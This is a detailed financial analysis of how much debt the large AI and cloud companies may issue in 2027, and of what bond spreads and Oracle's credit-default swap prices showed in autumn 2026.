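Matthias Reschke, who heads investment-grade financing in Europe at JPMorgan, said in late August that nobody doubted the bonds would sell and that the question was the price. Hyperscalers' bonds then paid about 55 basis points more than other companies' bonds in the American market, 东方财富网 reports. An extra 55 basis points on $1.7 trillion of new debt would cost about $9.4 billion a year, or about 1% of the $900 billion of operating cash flow that JPMorgan expects in 2027.

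The best argument for the optimistic view is that most of the hyperscalers can afford to keep raising the yield they offer until enough investors want to buy, so there may be no fixed limit on how much they can borrow. Lynam thinks their AI investments would probably still be worthwhile at slightly higher borrowing costs, given the returns they are aiming for. The argument is much weaker for Oracle, and it does little to reassure investors who bought older bonds at lower yields.

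Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management said in September that the market was fully able to absorb the new bonds. A month earlier, her colleagues Jordan Jackson and Jesse Liu had written that demand for dollar bonds alone "cannot comfortably absorb the supply ahead". But they did not expect a credit crisis, and they saw the companies' bond sales in other currencies as a sensible response.

Lynam mainly wants more information. Credit markets usually cope well when a company borrows heavily for one acquisition and then stops, but AI borrowing will go on for years and nobody knows the total. She thinks a company could reassure investors by promising, for example, not to sell more debt for several quarters after a large sale.

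### What the optimists stand to gain

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs earn fees from selling bonds. Alphabet paid its banks about half a percent on its Canadian bond sale. At that rate, $1.7 trillion of new debt would bring banks about $8.5 billion in fees, though the rate varies from deal to deal. American rules separate research analysts like Lynam from the bankers who arrange the deals. Reschke and Ablon work in arranging or selling debt, so they have more reason than Lynam to sound confident.

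Goldman's $510 billion estimate is more credible because a bank that sells bonds gains little from saying the bond market has limited room. But the estimate also supports Lynam's argument that private markets should provide more of the money, which could benefit Goldman because it arranges private deals and manages private funds.

Fund managers have other interests. Invesco says its portfolios may hold debt from the companies that Brill discusses, and those bonds are worth more if other investors share his confidence. But he also wants to buy more of them later at lower prices. Jackson and Liu end their article by recommending that investors pick bonds actively instead of tracking an index, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management charges more for active funds.

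Any bias in these estimates is more likely to be in the leverage limits or the 2029 earnings forecasts, because outsiders can't check those against company filings as they can the debt and current earnings.

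## How much will be borrowed in 2027, and when borrowing will level off

How much of their borrowing capacity the companies use in 2027 depends mainly on how much they build. In late November, the JPMorgan strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum forecast that AI capex would almost double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, and companies would sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds to help pay for it. According to 东方财富网, they expect growth in quarterly capex to slow sharply or stop by early 2028. A year earlier, forecasters underestimated 2026 borrowing by at least a quarter, so the 2027 bond forecast could easily be wrong by $100 billion.

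### What JPMorgan expects in 2027

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $1.4tn capex |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $450bn | 32% |
| Leveraged finance (junk bonds and leveraged loans) | $65bn | 5% |
| Securitised debt (bonds repaid from income such as data-centre rent) | $25bn–$35bn | about 2% |
| Everything else | $850bn–$860bn | about 61% |

The companies would raise a total of $540 billion to $550 billion from the three debt markets, about 39% of capex. The rest would have to come from their own cash, private lenders and new shares. In June JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow to pass $900 billion in 2027, which would be enough to cover the rest. But the cash is unevenly spread among them, and they would have little left for dividends.

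Bond sales would grow by only 22% from the $368 billion that JPMorgan counts for 2026, while capex would nearly double. JPMorgan's figures imply capex of a little over $700 billion in 2026, so bonds would fall from about half of capex to a third. Much of this apparent sharp turn away from the bond market is probably due to timing.

### Companies borrow before they build

Most data centres take years to build, and companies raise the money in advance, so JPMorgan expects much of the money raised in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028. A developer usually needs most of its budget in place before it signs the main contracts, but it pays the builders as the work proceeds and buys the chips near the end.

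Chips probably make up most of the cost of a data centre. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data centres from 2027 to 2031 for $7 trillion, or about $46 billion per gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion campus costs about $15 billion per gigawatt, and *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan used the same figure ($15 million per megawatt) as an example in June. The lower figure probably covers the site, the buildings and the power supply but not the chips. If so, about two-thirds of the money is spent late in the project, when the chips are bought.

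JPMorgan expects AI chips to need four times as much financing as power equipment by 2031. Lenders would be funding more of the equipment that loses value fastest.

The delay between borrowing and building changes the comparison between bonds and capex. If all the bonds sold in one year paid for the next year's building, the $368 billion from 2026 would cover 26% of capex in 2027. The $450 billion from 2027 would cover 32% of capex in 2028, assuming capex stayed at $1.4 trillion. By this measure, companies would rely on bonds slightly more in 2028 than in 2027.

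Companies also borrow early as a precaution. JPMorgan suspected in June that they wanted plenty of cash in case the economy weakened and borrowing costs jumped, 东方财富网 reports. Bond sales should therefore weaken before construction does. A fall in bond sales in mid-2027 could be an early sign of lower capital spending in 2028, or it could mean that companies had already borrowed enough.

### What counts as AI borrowing

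Published totals for 2026 range from $136 billion to $599 billion, mainly because they count different things and partly because some cover only part of the year. The highest forecast, from Morgan Stanley in June, was for more than $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide, according to the Jamaican Times' *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*.

| Who counted | Period | What it includes | Amount |
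|---|---|---|---|
| PIMCO | part of 2026 | Hyperscaler debt that qualifies for bond indices | about $136bn |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | January to June | All hyperscaler corporate bonds | $194bn |
| Sum of company sales | January to November | Bonds of the usual five and SpaceX, in all currencies | over $290bn |
| JPMorgan, August | full-year forecast | Hyperscalers, including about $85bn for data-centre projects | $317bn |
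| JPMorgan, November | full year | Public investment-grade bonds for AI capex | $368bn |
| JPMorgan, June | full-year forecast | Hyperscalers at home and abroad, plus data-centre and chip companies | about $420bn |
| Goldman Sachs | to early August | All AI-related debt | nearly $500bn |
| JPMorgan, August | full-year forecast | All technology, media and telecoms bonds, AI or not | $540bn |
| Morgan Stanley, June | full-year forecast | AI-related debt worldwide | over $570bn |
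| 金融界 | to 29 November | AI-related debt worldwide | $599bn |

Adding the $25 billion of bonds that Nvidia sold in June brings the total for company sales to about $315 billion, roughly $50 billion below JPMorgan's $368 billion. Special-purpose vehicles and other investment-grade borrowers could easily account for the difference, since JPMorgan expected about $85 billion of borrowing for data-centre projects alone. The comparison is approximate because JPMorgan may leave out some of the foreign-currency bonds.

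The widest count, which also includes riskier debt such as junk bonds and private loans, is about $230 billion higher than JPMorgan's. If the ratio between the two counts stayed the same in 2027, JPMorgan's $450 billion would correspond to roughly $730 billion of AI borrowing of every kind, and a headline could accurately report either number.

Two other totals measure all the debt that companies still owe, rather than a year's borrowing. In August JPMorgan found 31 AI and data-centre borrowers with more than $576 billion of bonds outstanding, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*. The similarity to the $570 billion and $599 billion in the table is a coincidence. Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the bank found $1.2 trillion of investment-grade debt at 75 companies with close ties to AI.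 Those companies included Apple and the electricity supplier Duke Energy, which have many reasons to borrow besides AI.

### Whether JPMorgan now expects less debt

JPMorgan's November forecast calls for $2.9 trillion of equity over five years. Its June forecast included $400 billion of new equity, according to JRJ's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026). Most of the apparent sevenfold increase comes from a change of definition.

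In project finance, equity is the part of the cost that the owner pays without borrowing, and it can come from the owner's ordinary cash flow. JPMorgan expects most of the $2.9 trillion to come from that cash flow. Its June forecast listed the companies' own cash separately, at $1 trillion, so the June figure comparable to the $2.9 trillion is $1.4 trillion.

| | June forecast, to 2030 | November forecast, 2027–2031 |
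|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $5.5tn | $7tn |
| Own cash and new shares | $1.4tn | $2.9tn |
| Debt | $4.1tn | $4.1tn, if the rest is all debt |
| Debt as a share of the total | 75% | 59% |

June's $4.1 trillion of debt consisted of $2.1 trillion of investment-grade bonds, $350 billion of leveraged finance, $300 billion of structured products and $1.4 trillion of alternative capital, such as private credit.

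JPMorgan therefore expects the funding mix to shift, but it doesn't expect the amount of debt to fall. It raised its estimate of the build-out's cost by $1.5 trillion and expects the companies to pay all of the increase themselves. The $2.9 trillion would bring bond investors no relief, because lenders would still have to provide about $4.1 trillion.

About half of the $1.5 trillion may come from a change in the years covered. The November forecast drops 2026, when capex was a little over $700 billion, and adds 2031. If capex in 2031 is about $1.4 trillion, that change alone adds nearly $700 billion.

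JPMorgan attributes the shift to the debt markets approaching their capacity. In August it estimated that they could absorb another $1.7 trillion, which borrowing of $450 billion a year would use up in less than four years.

### Other forecasts for 2027

Other forecasters mostly expect less growth than JPMorgan, but they don't all count the same companies. Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) covers Goldman's September forecast for the usual five companies. Colliander's *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta* (2026) gives the July forecast from the Swiss bank UBS. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the research firm TrendForce's forecast, which adds four Chinese companies.

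| Forecaster | Whose spending | Capex in 2027 | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI capex as a whole | $1.4tn | nearly 100% |
| TrendForce | Usual five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | over $1.5tn | 60% |
| Goldman Sachs | Usual five | $1.2tn | over 50% |
| S&P | Usual five and SpaceX | over $1.3tn | not given |
| UBS | Hyperscalers | about $840bn, from its growth rates | 25% |
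| Entext, a London research firm | AI capex | not given | about 25% |

Goldman also forecasts that AI investment worldwide will grow from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The worldwide total includes spending by many other companies and governments, so it is consistent with Goldman's figure of $1.2 trillion for the five companies.

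The disagreement is clearer in the growth rates than in the dollar totals. If capex grows by Entext's 25% from JPMorgan's implied base of a little over $700 billion, it will reach about $900 billion. The hyperscalers could then pay for nearly all of it from operating cash flow, and only the companies with weak cash flow would have to borrow much. If JPMorgan is right, the hyperscalers will need to find another $500 billion. UBS's forecast already looks low, because it put the hyperscalers' 2026 spending at $673 billion and four of them now plan to spend at least $720 billion.

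Forecasts of the borrowing itself are rarer. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects hyperscalers to sell $220 billion to $300 billion of bonds in 2027, after $279 billion in 2026. The middle of that range is slightly below the 2026 figure, while the bank's strategists expect a 22% rise in all investment-grade AI bonds. Both forecasts could be right if the growth comes from chip companies and data-centre projects, since a large bond sale by Broadcom would count towards the bank's total but not the asset manager's. In that case, hyperscaler borrowing might level off a year before AI borrowing as a whole.

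### What levelling off in 2028 would mean

JPMorgan's forecast of $7 trillion in capex from 2027 to 2031 is consistent with spending levelling off after 2027. It averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as the bank's forecast for 2027 alone. If capex grew much in 2028, it would have to fall later to stay within the total.

Most other forecasters also expect a slowdown in 2028, but they disagree about how sharp it will be. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow by 12% that year, and UBS expects 6%. Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the consultancy Capital Economics, expects AI investment to fall by about 10%, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026). An exception is the consensus forecast cited in Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, in which growth slows sharply in 2027 but capex still doubles from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion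 in 2030, an average increase of 19% a year.

These differences matter more for borrowing than they seem to, because companies only have to borrow for the part of capex that their cash doesn't cover. Suppose operating cash flow is $900 billion in 2027 and grows by 15% in 2028, an invented rate. With capex of $1.4 trillion, the gap in 2027 is $500 billion. In 2028 it depends on capex:

| Capex growth in 2028 | Capex | Gap left after operating cash flow |
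|---|---|---|
| −10% (Capital Economics) | $1.26tn | $225bn |
| None | $1.4tn | $365bn |
| 6% (UBS) | $1.48tn | about $450bn |
| 12% (Morgan Stanley) | $1.57tn | about $530bn |

In this example, the gap shrinks only if capex grows by less than about 10%. The slowdown Morgan Stanley forecasts would be sharp for a chipmaker, but the companies would still need slightly more outside money than the year before. The example somewhat exaggerates the gap, because JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion covers companies whose cash flow is not counted in the $900 billion.

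JPMorgan's plateau is also in quarterly spending, so total spending in 2028 could still be well above 2027's. If capex rose steadily from $275 billion in the first quarter of 2027 to $425 billion in the fourth, the year's total would be $1.4 trillion. If it then stayed at $425 billion a quarter, the 2028 total would be $1.7 trillion, or 21% more, and the gap in the example would widen to $665 billion. If most of the growth came early in 2027 instead, and quarterly spending then stayed flat through 2028, the 2028 total would be only slightly higher than 2027's. Goldman expects AI investment as a share of GDP to rise most year on year in the first half of 2027, which makes early growth more likely.

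The best reason to expect a plateau is that the companies may run short of money to spend. In June a Goldman team under Ryan Hammond estimated that hyperscalers could spend at most $1.4 trillion in 2027, given their own cash and the room in the investment-grade bond market, according to Long (2026), in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. JPMorgan now expects AI capex to match that figure, which was Goldman's extreme case. JPMorgan counts more companies, so the hyperscalers would not quite reach Goldman's ceiling, but they could not double their spending again without much more cash or many more willing lenders.

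Companies have given only faint signs of a slowdown. Alibaba said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent is considering how to get more out of its AI spending in 2028. Both are weak evidence about American companies' bond sales.

According to 中财网, Hamid and Rosenbaum think a plateau would make the supply of debt easier for credit investors to predict but could also unsettle markets, particularly if companies start forecasting no growth for the next quarter. They don't know how investors would react.

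### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters got the direction of 2026 right. In late 2025 JPMorgan expected record sales of investment-grade bonds in 2026, and Bank of America expected sales to rise by 11% to $1.84 trillion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). By late October corporate bond sales had passed the record from the pandemic, as Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, reports. But the forecasts for AI and technology were much too low:

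| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan: technology, media and telecoms bonds in 2026 | $400bn (November 2025) | $540bn (August 2026) | 35% |
| Morgan Stanley: AI debt in 2026 | $400bn (December 2025) | over $570bn (June 2026) | at least 43% |
| JPMorgan: investment-grade bonds for data centres over five years | $1.5tn (November 2025) | $2.1tn (June 2026) | 40% |
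| Analysts' consensus: hyperscalers' capex in 2027 | $920bn (June 2026) | $1.1tn (September 2026) | 20% |

Parameter gives JPMorgan's starting figure of $400 billion, and InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025) gives the $1.5 trillion. Morgan Stanley's revised forecast was still too low if it defines borrowing the same way as the count that had reached $599 billion by 29 November.

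In August, JPMorgan raised its forecast for technology, media and telecoms bonds to $540 billion, from an already raised $450 billion. 金融界 reports that the bank raised its forecast for technology companies other than hyperscalers from $78 billion to $146 billion, mainly because of Nvidia's bond sale. That $68 billion accounts for about three-quarters of the August increase. The bank was therefore most surprised over the summer by how much companies other than hyperscalers borrowed, which is a reason to doubt any 2027 forecast that covers only hyperscalers.

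J.P. Morgan Asset Management did better, forecasting $279 billion for hyperscalers. The usual five had sold at least $266 billion by the end of November. But the firm already knew the first-half figures, which made its task much easier than forecasting 2027.

If JPMorgan's $450 billion forecast proved too low by as much as its first forecast for 2026, companies would sell about $610 billion of investment-grade AI bonds in 2027. That is a plausible high case rather than a central forecast, because the 2026 errors arose as companies kept raising their capex plans, and lenders may not allow that again.

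Forecasters have also had to revise their predictions of a slowdown repeatedly. In June the consensus was that hyperscalers' capex growth would drop from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027. Three months later analysts had added $180 billion to their forecast for 2027. S&P also pushed back the date when it expected cash flow to recover. Forecasters have tended to predict a slowdown within a year or two and then postpone it when companies announce new plans, so the 2028 date deserves less confidence than the number of forecasters who share it would suggest.

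The latest revisions are downward for some companies. On 7 December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capex for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It blamed tighter financing and trouble with permits and construction. It cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% but for Amazon by only 2%. Lenders had been avoiding neoclouds since early November, so a shortage of willing lenders may already be limiting how much the weaker companies can build.

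## What bond, credit-default-swap and share prices showed in autumn 2026

Between mid-July and early December 2026 the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default nearly doubled. AI borrowers as a group also paid much more to borrow than other highly rated companies, whose spreads hardly moved in the US. Lenders may have charged more because they had so much AI debt to absorb, or because they had begun to doubt that they would be repaid. Prices suggest that the amount of debt was the main reason for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but that doubts about repayment increasingly mattered for Oracle and CoreWeave.

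### Summer: new bonds trade badly

Bonds from SpaceX and Amazon weakened first. SpaceX's 30-year bond lost almost 10% in the four weeks after its sale in June. Amazon's sale in July drew relatively few orders, and the bonds then traded weakly. A month earlier, investors had placed up to $85 billion of orders for Nvidia's $25 billion bond sale, JRJ (金融界) reports. JPMorgan found that spreads on some hyperscaler bonds had widened by about 15 basis points by early August, but they had already started to narrow in the week before it published that figure, according to JRJ.

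A quick recovery fits the view that investors just needed time to absorb the bonds. JPMorgan saw an orderly repricing and no weakening of the companies. *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* reports the bank's observation that securitised data-centre debt had held up better than AI companies' ordinary bonds. Data-centre income repays the securitised debt, so investors who expected the buildings to stand empty should have sold it too. This is only a rough test, because companies sell far less securitised debt and it usually comes with a claim on the buildings.

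Oracle's credit default swaps, by contrast, rose after the release of the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 raised doubts about how much OpenAI and its rivals could earn. The five-year swap rose by about 10 basis points on 17 July to close at 198.23 on ICE Data Services' figures, just above the previous record of 198.18 from March, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. S&P had cut Oracle's rating the week before. On the Monday after the record close, the swap reached 203, the highest since records began in late 2008, 金融界 reports.

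By 27 July the price of credit-default swaps on Oracle's debt had reached 212 basis points. Axios calculated that insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds at that price cost $212,000 a year. Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) gave a price of 80 basis points in November 2025, which works out to $80,000 a year for the same protection.

### September: a split market

By late September, investors were cautious about AI bonds but eager to buy almost everything else. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* reported an average spread of about 115 basis points for AI-related borrowers, based on Goldman Sachs data, and 78 for US investment-grade bonds as a whole, based on ICE BofA data. The second figure includes AI bonds, so if they made up about 5% of the index and had a spread of 115, the other bonds averaged about 76.

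The insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds that month to pay for an acquisition and received $65 billion of orders. The spread on its 30-year bond fell by 35 basis points during the sale. Loren Moran, a fund manager at Wellington Management, said recent acquisition financings by drug and insurance companies had needed little or no concession. The bank BNY said Alphabet, one of the market's highest-rated borrowers, had to offer a large concession in August. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some AI deals from AA-rated companies were priced close to BBB bonds.

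The fund managers in KSL's report disliked how much the big AI companies were borrowing and how hard the borrowing was to predict, but they weren't worried that the companies would default. Nick Elfner, co-head of research at Breckinridge Capital Advisors, said that a surprise debt sale only months after the last one can raise the compensation investors want on future deals.

Some institutions were also close to their limits on exposure to a single company. Moran said this became clear when they added the debt of data-centre vehicles to the bonds of the technology company behind them.

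The problem was too much new debt from a few companies, rather than the supply of bonds in general. US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds from January to August, 30% more than a year earlier, yet spreads outside AI stayed close to historic lows. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory, gave the coming supply as one reason for being selective about hyperscalers, but he also expressed doubt about AI itself, citing the "lack of visibility into that return on invested capital".

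### October: record swap prices

In early October, investors learned of several possible financings within a few days. Broadcom was planning another large deal just after starting a $60 billion debt financing to help Anthropic build computing capacity, and SpaceX was in talks to raise $40 billion for Nvidia chips. Mark Clegg, a bond trader at Allspring Global Investments, compared each announcement to another bidder competing for room on investors' balance sheets. On 8 October, five-year credit-default swaps reached records of 136 basis points for Broadcom and 261 for Oracle, according to 金融界, which does not name the data provider.

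Oracle's rise of 10.5 basis points that day is hard to explain by the supply of its own bonds. The company was reportedly discussing a plan for outside investors to fund a vehicle that would buy chips and rent them to Oracle. The plan would have reduced Oracle's near-term borrowing needs and eased the pressure on its rating. Investors may have worried about the rent, or sold AI credit of every kind because of the news about Broadcom and SpaceX.

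A week later CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Traders generally call a bond distressed when it yields at least ten percentage points more than a government bond, a sign that they see a serious risk of default.

There were also signs of strain beyond AI. On 23 October the average spread on corporate bonds worldwide reached 129 basis points, the widest since May 2025, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*. Treasury yields had fallen by more than 0.2 percentage points from their recent peak, so investors were demanding a larger premium to lend to companies even as government borrowing became cheaper. 정 does not name the index. It probably covers a different mix of bonds from the American figure of 78 basis points, because its level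 is so much higher, and comparing the two would then be misleading.

### What a swap price implies about default

Swap prices in early October implied a chance of more than 20% that Oracle would default within five years. The figure was about 16% for SpaceX and more than 7% for Nvidia, then the world's most valuable company. These figures come from a simple formula and overstate the chance of default that investors expect.

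The seller of a swap collects a yearly fee. If the company defaults, the seller pays the buyer whatever lenders fail to recover. Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed, so the seller loses 60 cents on each dollar insured. To break even, the seller has to charge roughly:

yearly swap price = yearly chance of default × (1 − recovery rate)

At Oracle's price of 261 basis points, the yearly chance of default is 2.61% ÷ 0.6 = 4.35%. The chance of no default in five years is then (1 − 0.0435)⁵, or 80%, so the chance of a default in that time is 20%. Traders also account for the timing of payments in their models, which could explain why the published figure was slightly higher.

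The formula can also convert a chance of default into a swap price. A 16% chance for SpaceX corresponds to a price of about 205 basis points, and a 7% chance for Nvidia to about 85. Broadcom's swap price of 136 basis points implies a chance of about 11%.

The result depends on the recovery rate, which nobody knows in advance. Oracle's price would imply a 15% chance of default if lenders recovered 20%, and a 29% chance if they recovered 60%.

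The larger problem is that sellers charge more than they need to break even, because Oracle would be most likely to default in a deep AI slump, when their other investments would probably be losing money too. If half of the 261 basis points were this extra charge, the expected chance of default over five years would be about 10%. That would still be high for an investment-grade company. Only a few percent of companies with Oracle's S&P rating have defaulted within five years.

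Banks that lend for Oracle-linked data centres push the price of Oracle's credit-default swaps up further by buying them as a hedge. Barclays found that $9.2 billion of the swaps were traded in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, up from $410 million in the same period a year earlier (Treasury & Risk, 2025). But some of the buyers were hedge funds and other investors who feared that Oracle would be downgraded to junk, so the banks' hedging explains only part of the rise.

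### A $67 billion week and a share sell-off

Hyperscalers returned to the bond market as soon as they had reported their results. Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026) reports that four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November. At the exchange rate implied by Meta's euro sale, the total is about $67 billion. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs for the same total.

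Alphabet and Meta sold all €15 billion of the euro bonds, and Meta sold $15 billion of the dollar bonds, so two other companies must have raised the remaining $35 billion. If those two companies made one sale each, there were five deals that week.

The names of the two borrowers are less certain. MarketWatch lists Microsoft and Oracle among the borrowers, which would end Microsoft's long absence from the bond market. Brill's tally of 30 November shows no bond sales by Microsoft, but it also leaves out what Alphabet and Meta sold that week, so it may be out of date. The $35 billion figure looks right, because adding it to the known sales by the usual five gives about $297 billion for the year to 5 November, close to Goldman's count of $296 billion. With SpaceX and Alphabet's later deals, the total by the end of November was about $325 billion.

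The known deals sold easily at the yields on offer:

| Sale | Month | Orders for each dollar or euro on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $25bn | June | up to 3.4 |
| Amazon | July | 2.5 |
| Aon, $13.5bn | September | 4.8 |
| Alphabet, €6bn | November | 2.9 |
| Meta, $15bn | November | 3.9 |
| Meta, €9bn | November | 5.9 |

During the dollar sale, Meta's banks cut the spread on its longest bond by nearly as much as Aon's banks had in September, but Meta still paid far more than in April. A large cut can simply mean that the banks' opening offer was generous.

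On 5 November, the last day of this run, the Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reports. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both lost a record amount of market value in dollars, and recovered some of it the next day. Shares were worth far more in 2026 than in earlier crashes, so the same percentage fall erased more dollars.

BofA Global put the average spread on investment-grade AI bonds at 148 basis points that day, against 77 for the rest of the market. The gap of 71 basis points is nearly twice September's, but some of the increase may be due to the change of source, since Goldman and BofA may count different companies as AI borrowers. The spread for other companies was about the same as in September, even though investors were selling off technology shares that day.

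#### Debt worries and the election

Reuters attributed the fall in shares to investors' worries about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier would slow the building of data centres. Nobody can say how much of the 5.5% fall each worry caused. The Nasdaq was already about 7% below its record before that day, so the election result cannot explain the whole decline since October.

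Bonds could in principle help to separate the causes. A political slowdown in construction would hurt chipmakers' shares, but it might help people who already own AI bonds, because the companies would borrow less. MarketWatch reports that some on Wall Street made this argument after the vote. Doubts about whether AI will pay off would hurt both shares and bonds. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether AI spreads widened or narrowed on 5 November, but BofA's figures give only the level that day.

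Investors who spoke the next day expected delay more than cancellation. Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, thought borrowing might slow in early 2027 while companies worked out the new political rules. Denny Fish, head of technology research at Janus Henderson, expected construction to continue but said its location and pace were now in question. If they were right, the election justified valuing chip companies' shares a little lower but gave little reason to expect anyone to default.

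### Late November to 4 December: Oracle's swap keeps rising

The spread on Oracle's five-year credit-default swaps rose 17 basis points to a record 356 in late November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). On 4 December it rose 21.27 basis points to 384.87, according to Markit data reported in 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026).

| Date | Oracle's five-year swap (basis points) | Data provider | Implied chance of default in five years, at 40% recovery |
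|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 80 | not named | 6% |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 | ICE Data Services | 15% |
| 17 July | 198 | ICE Data Services | 15% |
| 27 July | 212 | not named | 16% |
| 8 October | 261 | not named | 20% |
| 25 November | 356 | not named | 26% |
| 4 December | 385 | Markit | 28% |

The rise on 4 December followed reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell by 7.8%, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI, so a shortfall in OpenAI's revenue directly affects its ability to pay Oracle. This was the clearest case that autumn of doubts about AI revenue moving the price of debt.

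The bond yield also shows that banks' hedging cannot explain most of the swap price. Assuming five-year Treasuries yielded roughly 4.75%, Oracle's bond paid about 370 basis points more, so bond investors were charging nearly as much for default risk as swap sellers were.

Other technology shares fell too. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was only about 0.5% below its close on 5 November, after the earlier sell-off, but investors had since become more worried about Oracle in particular.

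### Whether Fitch, CNBC or JPMorgan moved prices

The evidence does not show that Fitch's November warning or CNBC's report on creditors moved prices. Both described AI spreads that had already widened, so they may have told investors little new. The effect of Fitch's earlier outlook is also hard to test, because it came out on 28 October, as Zengin Okay reports, and the companies began their $67 billion of sales the next day.

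Early on 26 November, Beijing time, 中财网 reported JPMorgan's forecast of $450 billion of borrowing in 2027. Oracle's credit-default swap had reached 356 basis points the day before. It was at about 364 when trading ended on 3 December, before the news about OpenAI's revenue moved it by 21 in a day. A rise of 8 basis points in more than a week is small for a swap that could move by 17 in a day, and the two figures may come from different providers. The forecast therefore had no visible effect on Oracle's swap, and no comparable daily prices are available for the other companies.

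Investors may also have expected a number like JPMorgan's. Three weeks earlier Goldman had forecast $440 billion of hyperscaler debt for 2027, up from the $420 billion it expected in September.

### More debt, or doubt about repayment

The supply explanation is strongest where one company's borrowing plans moved the price of another company's bonds. In February Oracle said how much it would borrow and how much it would raise by selling shares. Bank of America noted that the spread on Meta's bonds then fell by about three basis points, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle's plan did not affect Meta's ability to repay, but it removed some uncertainty about how many similar bonds investors would have to buy. The move was small, but it was in the direction the supply explanation predicts.

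Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) reports that Oracle's own bonds also rose, after weeks of trading like junk bonds. Their rise is weaker evidence for the supply explanation, because selling shares also made Oracle a safer borrower.

The supply of bonds is also the more plausible explanation for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, because their finances are strong. Investors had good reasons unrelated to default to charge them more, including limits on how much of one company's debt they could hold and the likelihood that they could buy a cheaper bond in a few months.

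The average spread for all AI borrowers makes these companies look riskier than they are. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index in July, more than any other company outside finance. BofA put AI's share of the investment-grade market at 5.14% in late October, or about $390 billion if the market is worth the $7.6 trillion that Goldman's figures imply. Oracle would then make up about 30% of AI bonds. If its bonds had a spread of 300 basis points on 5 November, an invented but plausible figure, they would contribute 90 of the 148 points in BofA's average. The other AI borrowers would average about 83 points, slightly above the 77 for the rest of the market.

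This estimate is rough, since BofA may define AI companies differently. A spread of 83 would still be high for companies like Alphabet, because most of the borrowers behind the 77 have lower ratings. Investors clearly charged the strong hyperscalers extra, but one weak company may account for much of the apparent jump in "AI spreads".

Bond supply explains much less of what happened to Oracle. The price of its credit-default swaps jumped in July on news of a Chinese competitor and in December on news of OpenAI's revenue, and neither meant that Oracle would sell more bonds. The price also kept reaching record highs while other American companies' spreads stayed low. Traders had therefore become more worried about repayment, even if the implied 28% chance of default is too high. CoreWeave's distressed bonds are also consistent with worry about repayment.

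For a weak borrower the two explanations also overlap, because each new bond gives investors more debt to absorb and the company more interest to pay. At a yield of 8.47%, each $10 billion that Oracle borrowed would cost it $847 million a year, about $350 million more than at 5%. Higher yields may not slow the borrowing much. Tim Kurpis of the fund manager AllianceBernstein said in October that higher costs were not holding back AI financing.

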